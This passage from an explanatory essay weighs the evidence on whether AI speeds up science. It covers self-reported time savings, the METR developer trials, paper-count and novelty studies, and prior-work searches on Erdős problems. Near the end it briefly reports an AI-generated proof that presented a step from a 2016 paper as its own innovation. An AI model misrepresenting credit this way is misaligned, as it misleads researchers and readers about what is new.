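About half of the scientists also told the Google team that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. Something similar can happen in Gans's model, where scientists may settle for questions closer to existing knowledge because AI can fill the gaps. A simpler reason may be that AI is best at familiar kinds of work, so familiar projects now take less effort relative to risky ones. A study of 41 million papers similarly found that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow science's focus. If the saved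 hours go mostly into safer projects, 21% more research could produce less than 21% more discovery.

### Do people know when they are faster?

All these estimates of time saved depend on people judging their own speed. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested that judgement on software developers, whose work resembles much of the coding and analysis in science. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the study's design. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, where they averaged five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so the developers couldn't use it only on the tasks that suited it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

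Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Seven hours out of 40 is a saving of 17.5%, close to the 20% that these developers wrongly believed they had saved, so a survey answer of this size is compatible with no saving at all. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville raised the same doubt about OpenAI's survey, and told reporters that AI enthusiasts are especially bad at judging their own productivity. The scientists' figure could still be right, because the developers knew their code unusually well and had little to learn from AI, whereas scientists often use it for unfamiliar methods.

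METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The following February, METR (2026) judged the data unreliable. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so their absence makes the measured speedup too small.

*AI coding tools and productivity* reports a raw speedup of 18% among ten developers from the first trial and 4% among 47 new ones, though the 4% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A blogger's reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Some posts presented the 18% as METR's new finding, but METR had drawn no such conclusion, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer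 productivity research*.

METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. So the 19% slowdown is a sound measurement, but of tools that are now several generations old, and the later speedups are not sound measurements. Better models make it more likely that scientists really are saving time, but they don't make scientists any better at estimating how much.

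### More papers from the same people

Paper counts, at least, don't depend on anyone's memory. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

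To detect the use of language models, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. This showed which words people tended to use and which the model preferred. The team then flagged later abstracts whose wording looked more like the model's. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the point when that author began using a language model, and compared the author's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

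Authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN after they adopted AI. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN.

This pattern suggests that much of the gain comes from easier writing. A biologist in Seoul who no longer spends weeks on English prose can publish finished results sooner. Other scientists benefit from reading them earlier, but the experiments themselves take just as long. Some of the increase may also come from scientists writing up a backlog of old results, which would raise output only temporarily.

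Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. People who take up a new tool may be more ambitious than those who don't. The method also uses a paper to date each author's adoption, so adoption always falls in a period when the author was publishing. This can make the tool seem to raise output more than it does. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit the model's text, which could make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

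The team then asked whether polished writing still indicated good research. They scored the complexity of each abstract's language by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been accepted, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

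This finding is about the link between style and quality, and doesn't show whether AI-assisted papers are worse on average. But it means editors and reviewers can no longer use style as a rough way to sort papers, just as they have more papers to sort.

### Wider reading

The evidence on access is stronger. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues treated the launch as a natural experiment, and used records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv to compare people who arrived from Bing with those who arrived from Google. Relative to Google users, Bing users began to open books 26% more often. They also began to open papers that were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

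Authors who adopted language models became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. The shift over this period was the opposite of what critics had feared. They expected chatbots to send everyone to the same famous papers, because those papers appear so often in the training text.

Invented references can't explain the change in citations, because the team counted only references it could confirm as real, according to CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). An author may still cite a real paper without reading it because a chatbot suggested it. The Bing data are more convincing on this point, since they record people opening the documents.

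Together, the two findings are direct evidence that language models help scientists find work they would otherwise have missed. But most of the shifts are modest, and nobody has linked them to better results. A reading list that is a few months newer is a much smaller change than American biochemists' loss of German journals in the First World War.

### Papers and progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the number of papers published does not measure scientific progress. They point out that the number published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. If they are right, the increase in papers after researchers adopted AI does not by itself show that AI has sped up science a great deal.

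They blame incentives that reward scientists for quantity. AI makes papers easier to produce but not necessarily breakthroughs, so it could widen the gap between publication and progress. It also lets researchers use methods they don't fully understand, which spreads errors. Each scientist may gain from publishing more while science as a whole slows down, because everyone has more to read and check. They think science is better than a market at rewarding truth but worse at adjusting to a technological shock.

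The argument depends on why progress failed to keep up with papers, and bad incentives are only one possible explanation. Another is that discoveries have become harder to make. In the earlier example of the growth equation, the research workforce grew by 3% a year, so after a century there would be about 19 times as many researchers. If each wrote as many papers as before, and none were junk, there would also be about 19 times as many papers a year, but knowledge would still be growing by only 1% a year.

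If discoveries are getting harder, science needs more research effort, and AI can supply some of it. But a tool that produces more papers does harm if scientists already have more than they can read. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the historical trend can't show which matters more.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, the number of papers grew faster than before in computer science and physics, but in mathematics growth was marginal outside Asia. Biomedical papers jumped in 2023, which the team attributes mainly to recovery from the pandemic. Most trends in vocabulary, structure and collaboration continued much as before. The team found little sign of a broad decline, which partly answers the fear of harm.

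That is weak evidence against the most alarming version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a worthless paper can have the usual sections, many technical terms and a long list of references. For the same reason, steady trends in how papers are written can't show that AI has failed to speed up discovery, despite what the paper's title suggests. The data also end in 2025, before AI's largest successes in mathematics.

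A delay between adopting AI and measuring faster progress may be normal. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares the present with the "productivity paradox" of the 1980s, when companies bought computers in huge numbers but economists could find no effect in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had reorganised their work around the machines. If AI follows the same pattern, flat measures of progress in 2026 would be a poor guide to progress in 2036.

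A reader also called the framing of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay misleading, in a comment on a repost titled *How AI could slow scientific progress*. The complaint has some merit. The essay opens with predictions that AI will cure cancer and fit a century of progress into a decade. Those predictions assume AI systems that do much of the research themselves, whereas the production-progress paradox mainly concerns tools that help people write more papers. Mathematics already has systems of the first kind, and in that field we can count problems solved instead of papers published.

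## Can citations and wording reveal new ideas?

Counting papers gives a routine result the same weight as a breakthrough, so several research groups have tried to measure how new each paper is, using statistics that can be computed for millions of papers. These novelty indicators are based on a paper's references, its later citations or its wording. Their results for AI seem to conflict. One large study found that AI-assisted research covers a narrower range of topics than other research, and another found that it is more creative. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the indicators work.

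### Unusual pairs of journals

An article on heart valves that cites only heart journals makes no unexpected connection, but one that also cites a fluid mechanics journal may have brought two subjects together. Brian Uzzi and colleagues turned this idea into a score in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). They counted how often each pair of journals in a paper's references occurred across the literature, then repeatedly shuffled the citations at random to estimate how often the pair would occur by chance.

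Suppose two journals appear together 4 times, while the shuffled versions average 16 times with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 4. The pair scores (4 − 16)/4 = −3, so it is much rarer than expected by chance. Uzzi and colleagues looked at each paper's typical and most unusual pairs, and found that highly cited papers tended to combine mostly conventional pairs with a few very unusual ones.

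A later version by Lee, Walsh and Wang (2015) needs less computing. Suppose a year's papers contain a million pairs of cited journals, with journal A in 10,000 of them and journal B in 5,000. By chance, A and B should be paired about 10,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 50 times. If they are paired 5 times, the pair is a tenth as common as expected. A paper's novelty score depends on its rarest pairs.

A journal is a crude proxy for an idea. *Nature* and *PLOS ONE* publish on almost everything, so you can tell little about a cited paper's subject from its appearance in either. Authors also cite papers they have barely used. And two subjects may rarely be cited together because combining them isn't useful.

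### Does a paper replace its sources?

The disruption index looks at what happens after publication. If later authors cite a new paper and stop citing the older work behind it, the new paper has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably extended it. The formula is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the new paper. Researchers often count citations over five years. D runs from −1 to 1.

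For example, suppose a paper has two references. Over five years, three papers cite it but neither reference, one cites it together with one of its references, and two cite only the references. Then D = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.33. If the author had also cited a popular method that four other papers cite, c, the number of papers citing only the references, would rise from 2 to 6. D would fall to 2/10 = 0.2, although the idea in the paper would be the same.

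A low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, give a score of 0.62 to Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA and −0.22 to a 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham on calculating the behaviour of electrons. Kohn and Sham's paper was part of the work behind a Nobel Prize, and it built on a theorem that later authors kept citing.

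A high disruption score can come from reputation. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, found that papers from leading AI institutions more often become substitutes for the AI papers they cite, because later authors cite the newer paper and skip the original. The index counts this as disruption, even if the newer paper's only advantage is that it came from a more famous laboratory.

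Park and colleagues reported that average disruption had fallen steeply since 1945, which many people took as a sign that science was slowing. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributed the decline to flaws in the data. If a database records no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. The critique found that most papers scoring exactly 1 had no recorded references, and that such papers had become rarer over time.

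The average score can fall sharply just because fewer papers lack references. Suppose 10% of papers in an early year lack references and score 1, while the rest average 0.02. The overall average is 0.118. If only 2% lack references in a later year and the rest still average 0.02, the overall average falls by two-thirds, to about 0.04.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replied that the decline remains after removing the papers without references, even with the critics' preferred dataset and metric. It added that the critics' own regression, designed to allow for the problem, still showed a statistically significant decline in both papers and patents. It also counted nearly 100 studies that documented a decline, some using measures that don't rely on citations.

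Missing references probably exaggerate the fall in the raw average, but they don't seem to explain all of it. With millions of papers, even a tiny decline would be statistically significant, but according to the reply, this one is also large in practical terms. However, reference lists have grown longer over the decades, and extra references tend to pull the score towards zero, as in the example above. So a real fall in the index doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in new ideas.

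### New phrases and distant texts

Other indicators use the text itself. One by Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) scores a paper 1 if its title or abstract contains a phrase that no earlier paper used and that at least one later paper repeats, and 0 otherwise. The paper that introduced "polymerase chain reaction", a method of copying DNA, would score 1.

Text embeddings allow a finer comparison. A language model assigns each text a list of numbers, called its embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a new paper has the embedding (1, 0), and the two earlier papers have (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the new paper's numbers by the matching numbers for each earlier paper and adding the results gives similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. The new paper's distance from the most similar earlier paper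 is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

A paper's wording is often a poor guide to whether its ideas are new. A proof of a famous conjecture may need no new phrase in its abstract, and its text may closely resemble those of failed attempts. But a new name for a slightly improved program counts as a new word. Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, checked some of the new terms in AI papers by hand. They found DeepDTA, a program that predicts how strongly drugs bind to their targets, ClassyFire, which classifies chemicals, and the phrase "predict drug repositioning". They took these examples as confirmation that AI opens up new research. Some of the tools may well do so, but AI researchers name nearly every model they build, which gives their papers an advantage when new terms are counted.

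### A study of 41 million papers

The largest study to apply measures of this kind to AI is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

The team trained a language model called BERT on titles and abstracts to find the papers that used AI. The positive examples came from AI journals and conferences, and the negative ones from a random sample of other papers. The model classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers, three to each paper, without seeing the model's answers. Against their labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that did use AI with the share of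 AI papers that it found.

That is good accuracy, but AI papers are so rare in this collection that even a low false-alarm rate would matter. If the model wrongly flagged 0.2% of the other 41 million papers, about 82,000 of the 310,957 papers it flagged would be mistakes. One known mistake was a geology paper whose abstract contained the words "representing" and "deep", which the model associated with deep learning.

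Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But as a group, AI papers covered a narrower range of knowledge. Their "knowledge extent" was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers, and the papers that cited them engaged with each other 22% less.

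To measure knowledge extent, Hao and colleagues used an embedding to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space. For each field, they randomly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers, then measured the distance from the average position of each batch to the paper farthest from it. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the median distances for the two groups.

The same calculation works on a line. Four papers at positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 have an average position of 4, and the farthest paper is 6 away, so the extent is 6. Four papers at 0, 3, 6 and 7 also average 4, but their extent is only 4. The first batch has the greater extent although three of its four papers sit close together. Knowledge extent is a poor guide to where most of the papers are because it measures only the distance from the average to the farthest paper.

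The team therefore also calculated entropy, which measures how evenly papers spread across the space and doesn't depend on one outlier. Entropy was lower for AI papers in all six fields. AI papers also had a smaller knowledge extent in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. So the narrowing probably doesn't result from the choice of measure.

The team measured a distance in embedding space, although the paper's summary describes the result as AI adoption shrinking the volume of topics that scientists study by 4.63%. The team compared AI papers with an equal number of other papers, and AI papers are under 1% of the total, so the result does not show that science as a whole became 4.63% narrower. Papers that share a method also share some vocabulary, which brings their embeddings closer together. A thousand biology papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow for the same reason.

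### Less conversation between papers

Follow-on engagement measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. Five papers that cite one original form ten pairs. If one paper cites the other in two of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers than for other papers. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds," in which many researchers work around the same popular paper without building on each other's work.

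A more favourable explanation is that a useful tool attracts users from unrelated subjects. A malaria researcher and a wheat researcher who use the same image-recognition program, for example, have little reason to cite each other. The study gives some support for this. Papers citing an AI paper spread over an area 3.46% wider than those citing other papers, and pairs that did not cite each other were typically further apart in subject than pairs that did.

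Hao and colleagues point out that the very closest pairs did not cite each other, which suggests that some researchers unknowingly duplicate work. This is plausible, but the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation as pairs with one, so the closest pairs were more likely to come from the larger group anyway.

The team also examined why AI use was higher in some topics than in others. Funding and earlier citations made little difference, but topics with more data had more AI use. Hao and colleagues worry that this draws scientists away from important questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. They measured data abundance by how often titles and abstracts used words such as "data" and "dataset". Those words are very common in AI papers, so the measure partly reflects the AI use it is supposed to explain.

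### Who were the AI users?

The figures of 3.02 and 4.84 compare people who already differed in many ways before any of them used AI. The study counts scientists as AI users if they have published an AI paper, so prolific authors are more likely to qualify. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with 3 papers would have about a 2% chance of qualifying, and someone with 60 papers about a 36% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

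A comparison in the supplement addresses part of this problem. The team compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts up to then but never adopted it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year. In a similar comparison of scientists with similar early output, AI users published about 10% more papers. These gains are much smaller than the headline figures, and they may still partly reflect differences in ambition, funding or supervisors. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

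Most of the AI in the study is also old. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later. The team repeated most of its analyses on these papers alone and found results in the same directions, though it called the evidence preliminary. The method also relies on titles and abstracts, so it misses AI use that they don't mention, such as a chemist planning an experiment with a chatbot.

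Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves. That was sensible for studying AI as a tool in other sciences, but it excludes the field where AI has most clearly solved open problems. The study is good evidence of how natural scientists used machine learning up to the early 2020s, but not of what happens when an AI system proposes the idea and works out the proof.

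### Are AI papers more creative?

Ding, Lawson and Shapira reached a more positive conclusion in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (June 2026). They compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, from 2004 to 2024. They measured novelty by unusual pairs of cited journals and, separately, by new phrases that later papers reused. To measure creativity, they ranked papers by novelty and by citations, averaged the two ranks, and counted the top tenth as highly creative.

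In their summary, AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach this top tenth. In the main results table, the range is slightly wider, from 4.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the type of novelty and how many years of citations are counted. These gains are substantial, since between 6% and 11% of papers without AI reached the top tenth before adjustments.

Novelty varied greatly with the type of AI use. Tool papers apply an existing model to a problem, for instance by using a standard image-recognition program to count cells. Adaptation papers change the model to suit the problem. Foundational papers develop AI methods themselves. The table shows how much more likely each type was to have each kind of novelty than papers without AI, after adjustment for field, year, team size and similar factors.

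| Type of AI paper | In the top tenth for unusual journal pairs | Introduced a reused new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | +19.1 points | +2.3 points |
| Adaptation | +12.0 points | +10.2 points |
| Foundational | +10.3 points | +7.3 points |

Ding and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf AI mainly produces new combinations, while adapted AI more often produces new concepts. But they concede that the first result may be largely mechanical. A paper that applies a computer-vision program to cell biology has to cite both computer-vision and biology papers, so it will have an unusual mix of references even if it finds nothing surprising about cells.

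The result for new phrases depends on the adjustments. In the raw data, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase, at 20.6% against 22.4%, and tool papers were the least likely, at 17.9%. The adjustments are reasonable, since a longer abstract has more room for new phrases, but the adjusted figure deserves less confidence because they reverse the direction of the result. Names for new models may also explain some of the adaptation papers' advantage.

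The creativity measure averages a paper's ranks for novelty and citations, neither of which shows whether its result is right. If novelty and citations were unrelated, an average rank of about 78 out of 100 would put a paper in the top tenth. A paper ranked 99 for citations could then qualify with a novelty rank of 60. AI papers attract many citations, some of which may reflect fashion. *When AI meets science*, a preprint from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, calls their citation advantage "unwarranted" and reports that AI-supported papers have substantially higher retraction rates in most fields.

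### Fields where AI made more difference

Bianchini and colleagues found that AI's effect on novelty varies widely between fields. They analysed about three million papers from 80 fields between 2000 and 2022, and scored novelty by wording instead of citations. Overall, papers that used AI had about 8% higher odds of introducing a new word that was later reused elsewhere, and about 22% higher odds for a new pairing of phrases.

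They then asked whether AI helps more where knowledge is fragmented. They called a field "rough" if its papers often cited unusual combinations of sources. Cancer imaging, for example, draws on medicine, molecular biology and data analysis, while workflow management tends to build on its own earlier work. In rough fields, AI papers introduced more new words and phrases than non-AI papers did, but there was little or no difference in the other fields.

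| Pattern for AI papers | Examples |
|---|---|
| More novel and more cited | Cancer imaging, blood cancer, drug targets |
| More cited, but little more novel | Protein families, human genetics |
| Little gain, or a loss | Project estimation, production rates |

The examples come from simple averages, so they don't account for differences in team size or the number of references. The pattern fits the argument that AI helps people search through more possible combinations than they could alone, but it could also arise because fields such as cancer imaging had plenty of digital data and money. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure data and computing resources directly.

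Computing power seems to be correlated with novelty. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, estimated that papers using neither AI nor a supercomputer had about a 5% chance of introducing a new term that others reused. The chance was slightly higher for papers using one of the two and 16% for papers using both. Laboratories with access to supercomputers also tend to have more money and well-known staff, so the machines may not be the cause.

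### How both results can be right

Hao and colleagues measured how far apart AI papers are from each other, whereas Ding and colleagues scored how unusual each paper was compared with the literature. AI can make a typical paper more unusual while also making papers more alike as a group. For example, if 100 biologists each apply the same image-recognition program to cells, each paper may score as unusual because it cites a pair of journals that biologists rarely cite together. But all 100 papers have similar subjects and methods, so together they cover a narrow range of research.

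Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers have lower disruption scores, which seems harder to reconcile with greater creativity. Some of the difference may come from the formula. Suppose a biology paper has 30 later papers that cite it alone, 10 that cite both it and its references, and 60 that cite only its references. Its score is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. If the same paper also cites a famous AI method that 10,000 other papers cite, its score drops to 20/10,100, or about 0.002. Citing a popular AI method therefore makes a paper look less disruptive, even though it also makes the paper look more novel when novelty is measured by the pairs of journals it cites.

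The studies also cover different fields. Ding and colleagues include computer science and the social sciences, which Hao and colleagues leave out. But the difference between measuring one paper and measuring a group of papers would be enough to produce both results, even with identical data.

It is less clear whether the narrowing harms science. If 100 groups test the same method on similar cells, they may find out sooner whether it works, but they may also miss something more important by leaving other questions alone. Across subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no relation between breadth of topics and average citations or disruption. So their data don't show that a narrower field produces less important work, at least by those measures.

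### Better search or new knowledge?

An unusual reference list can also come from better search alone. Suppose a chatbot shows a heart researcher a relevant paper on fluid mechanics, and she cites it in her introduction. Her novelty score rises even if the chatbot didn't change her experiment or its result. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI changes what authors cite.

Suppose instead that the fluid-mechanics paper gives her an idea for a better heart valve, and tests show that the valve works. She has created new knowledge, but her reference list may be the same as before, as it may be if the valve fails. The indicator measures which sources she brought together, and those are the same in all three cases.

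Swanson's fish-oil paper would probably have scored well on such an indicator, but its references could not show whether fish oil helps patients. Only a clinical trial could test that, and a trial can add new knowledge even if the paper reporting it has an entirely conventional reference list.

Unusual combinations don't reliably indicate new questions either. Fu and Ding (2026), in *Embedding or bridging?*, studied 489,409 articles that used AI in science or were related to it. Articles written by different kinds of departments together, such as a computing group and a biology group, drew on a wider range of knowledge than those from a single department, but the problems they studied were not correspondingly more novel. Adding an AI specialist may therefore widen the range of work that biologists cite without changing the question they study.

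## How can one tell whether an AI's answer was already published?

In a prior-work search, people take a result that someone claims is new and look systematically for an earlier version. This can show whether a paper's main result was already published, which novelty indicators can't. The best-documented searches concern the problems that Paul Erdős posed across more than 1,500 papers. In the first months of these searches, most of the correct answers that AI systems gave to "open" Erdős problems were found to have already been published.

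### Ten problems on the wrong list

In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, set up a website to track Erdős's problems. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

One evening that month Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. He put it to ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then ran the site's other open problems through the company's GPT-5 model and found published solutions to ten.

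Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. According to a report quoted on Slashdot, Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper that solved the problem.

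Sawhney and Sellke later described the label "open" similarly in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They wrote that in practice it meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

The finds were still useful, because mathematicians waste time on problems that others have already solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney had worked for a while on problem 490 before he found a solution from 1976, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Several of GPT-5's ten would have been hard to find with an ordinary search engine:

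- Erdős and a co-author posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and any of those might have contained the answer.
- A 1984 paper settles problem 515 by proving something more general, in different vocabulary. It mentions neither Erdős nor his question.
- The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. It relies on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

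GPT-5 also found published partial progress on ten other problems, and in at least one case it added a step. Part of problem 750 asks for a large set of points in a network with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found shows how to divide nearly all the points into two groups, with no links inside either group. GPT-5 deduced that the larger group is the set Erdős wanted, since it must contain nearly half of the points. The deduction is easy, but a search engine could not have made it. The ten full solutions were already published, so finding them was knowledge access, the first level on the scale from retrieval to new concepts.

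### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Two months later, Google DeepMind tried to solve the open problems instead of searching for published solutions. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia is an AI agent that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and then checks it. The table shows how many answers remained after each stage.

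| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open on Bloom's site | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

The other 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 that the mathematicians graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though Aletheia's checker had passed them.

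Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers addressed questions Erdős did not mean to ask. Some technical terms have several accepted meanings, and Aletheia often picked one that made the problem trivial. In other cases, the website had a copying error, or Erdős had misstated the problem himself.

The success rate per attempt was therefore 13 in 700, or 1.9%, for any meaningful answer and 4 in 700, or 0.6%, for a new one. A separate database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed similar rates of one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that people seldom publish failures, while successes go viral.

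Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 answers into four categories, which fit the five-step scale fairly well.

| Category | Problems | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Literature identification: Aletheia found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 1 (retrieval) |
| Independent rediscovery: Aletheia worked out a solution, and people then found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 2 (rediscovery) |
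| Partial AI solution: the first correct answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 | 4 (new result, known methods) |
| Autonomous resolution: the first correct answer to the whole problem | 652, 1051 | 3 for problem 652, 4 for problem 1051 |

Problem 652 belongs on the third step, joining published findings, because its answer follows immediately from results already in print. The strongest of the four new answers was the one to problem 1051, which mathematicians and AI systems later extended into a research paper. DeepMind's experts thought that none of the four answers would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

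### Nine new results become four

At one point the team thought it had nine new solutions. Further searching had cut the number to five by the time the team posted the paper in January 2026, and the version of 5 February lists four. The number fell each time because earlier work turned up, not because of mistakes in the mathematics. Between the two versions, the answer to problem 935 moved from the new results to the rediscoveries, so the total stayed at 13.

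Problem 935 is about the "powerful part" of a number, which keeps only the primes that divide it more than once. For example, 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5, so its powerful part is 2³ × 3² = 72. Erdős asked, among other things, whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can exceed any chosen multiple of n². Aletheia's method was to find consecutive numbers n and n + 1 that each equal their own powerful part, and choose a pair for which n + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime. One such case is 9,800 = 2³ × 5² × 7², 9,801 = 99² and 9,802 = 58 × 13². The powerful part of their product is therefore more than 13² = 169 times n². Larger primes give larger multiples, so the answer is yes.

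After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that he had posted the same construction in a comment on a different problem on 20 November 2025, twelve days before Aletheia's run began. The team checked Aletheia's logs and found it had not opened the page. The comment was also too recent to be in the model's training data, so Aletheia did not copy van Doorn. The answer no longer counts as new knowledge, but it is still evidence that Aletheia could solve a problem of this kind, which the team compared to an exercise for graduate students.

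Deciding whether an earlier result is "the same" can also take judgement. For problem 659, Feng and colleagues found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, but the post left out one of the cases needed for a full solution. They still counted Aletheia's complete answer as a rediscovery.

### Why novelty takes longer to check than correctness

Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question, although they had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part. A competent reader can check every step of a proof, but a literature search has no clear end, because an earlier solution may use other terms, be in another language or appear as a passing remark. The answer to Problem 1089, for example, was in a remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that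 Erdős had asked the question.

A formal proof checker such as Lean can't show whether a proof has already been published. Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a precisely written proof follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who found the proof or when. A proof copied from a 1977 paper therefore passes as easily as a new one. Lean also can't determine whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant. Searching the existing libraries of formal proofs wouldn't settle whether a proof is new either, because they contain only a tiny fraction of published mathematics.

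A dispute in August 2026 showed that checking whether a proof is correct is different from checking whether it is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten AI-generated results with Lean certificates, on problems whose main result, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, complained that one proof presented a step from a 2016 paper as its own innovation. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* identifies that paper as work by Miller and a collaborator. The paper was the first hit in a Google search for four obvious keywords. Scientific American also reported a similar complaint about a second result, and OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement.

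None of this cast doubt on the proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed the assessments of all ten and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

Time spent searching for prior work also matters for estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Feng and colleagues note that people usually support such estimates with cases where AI finished a task faster than a person would have. These estimates leave out the hours people spent checking wrong answers and searching the literature for earlier versions of right ones.

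### "Subconscious plagiarism"

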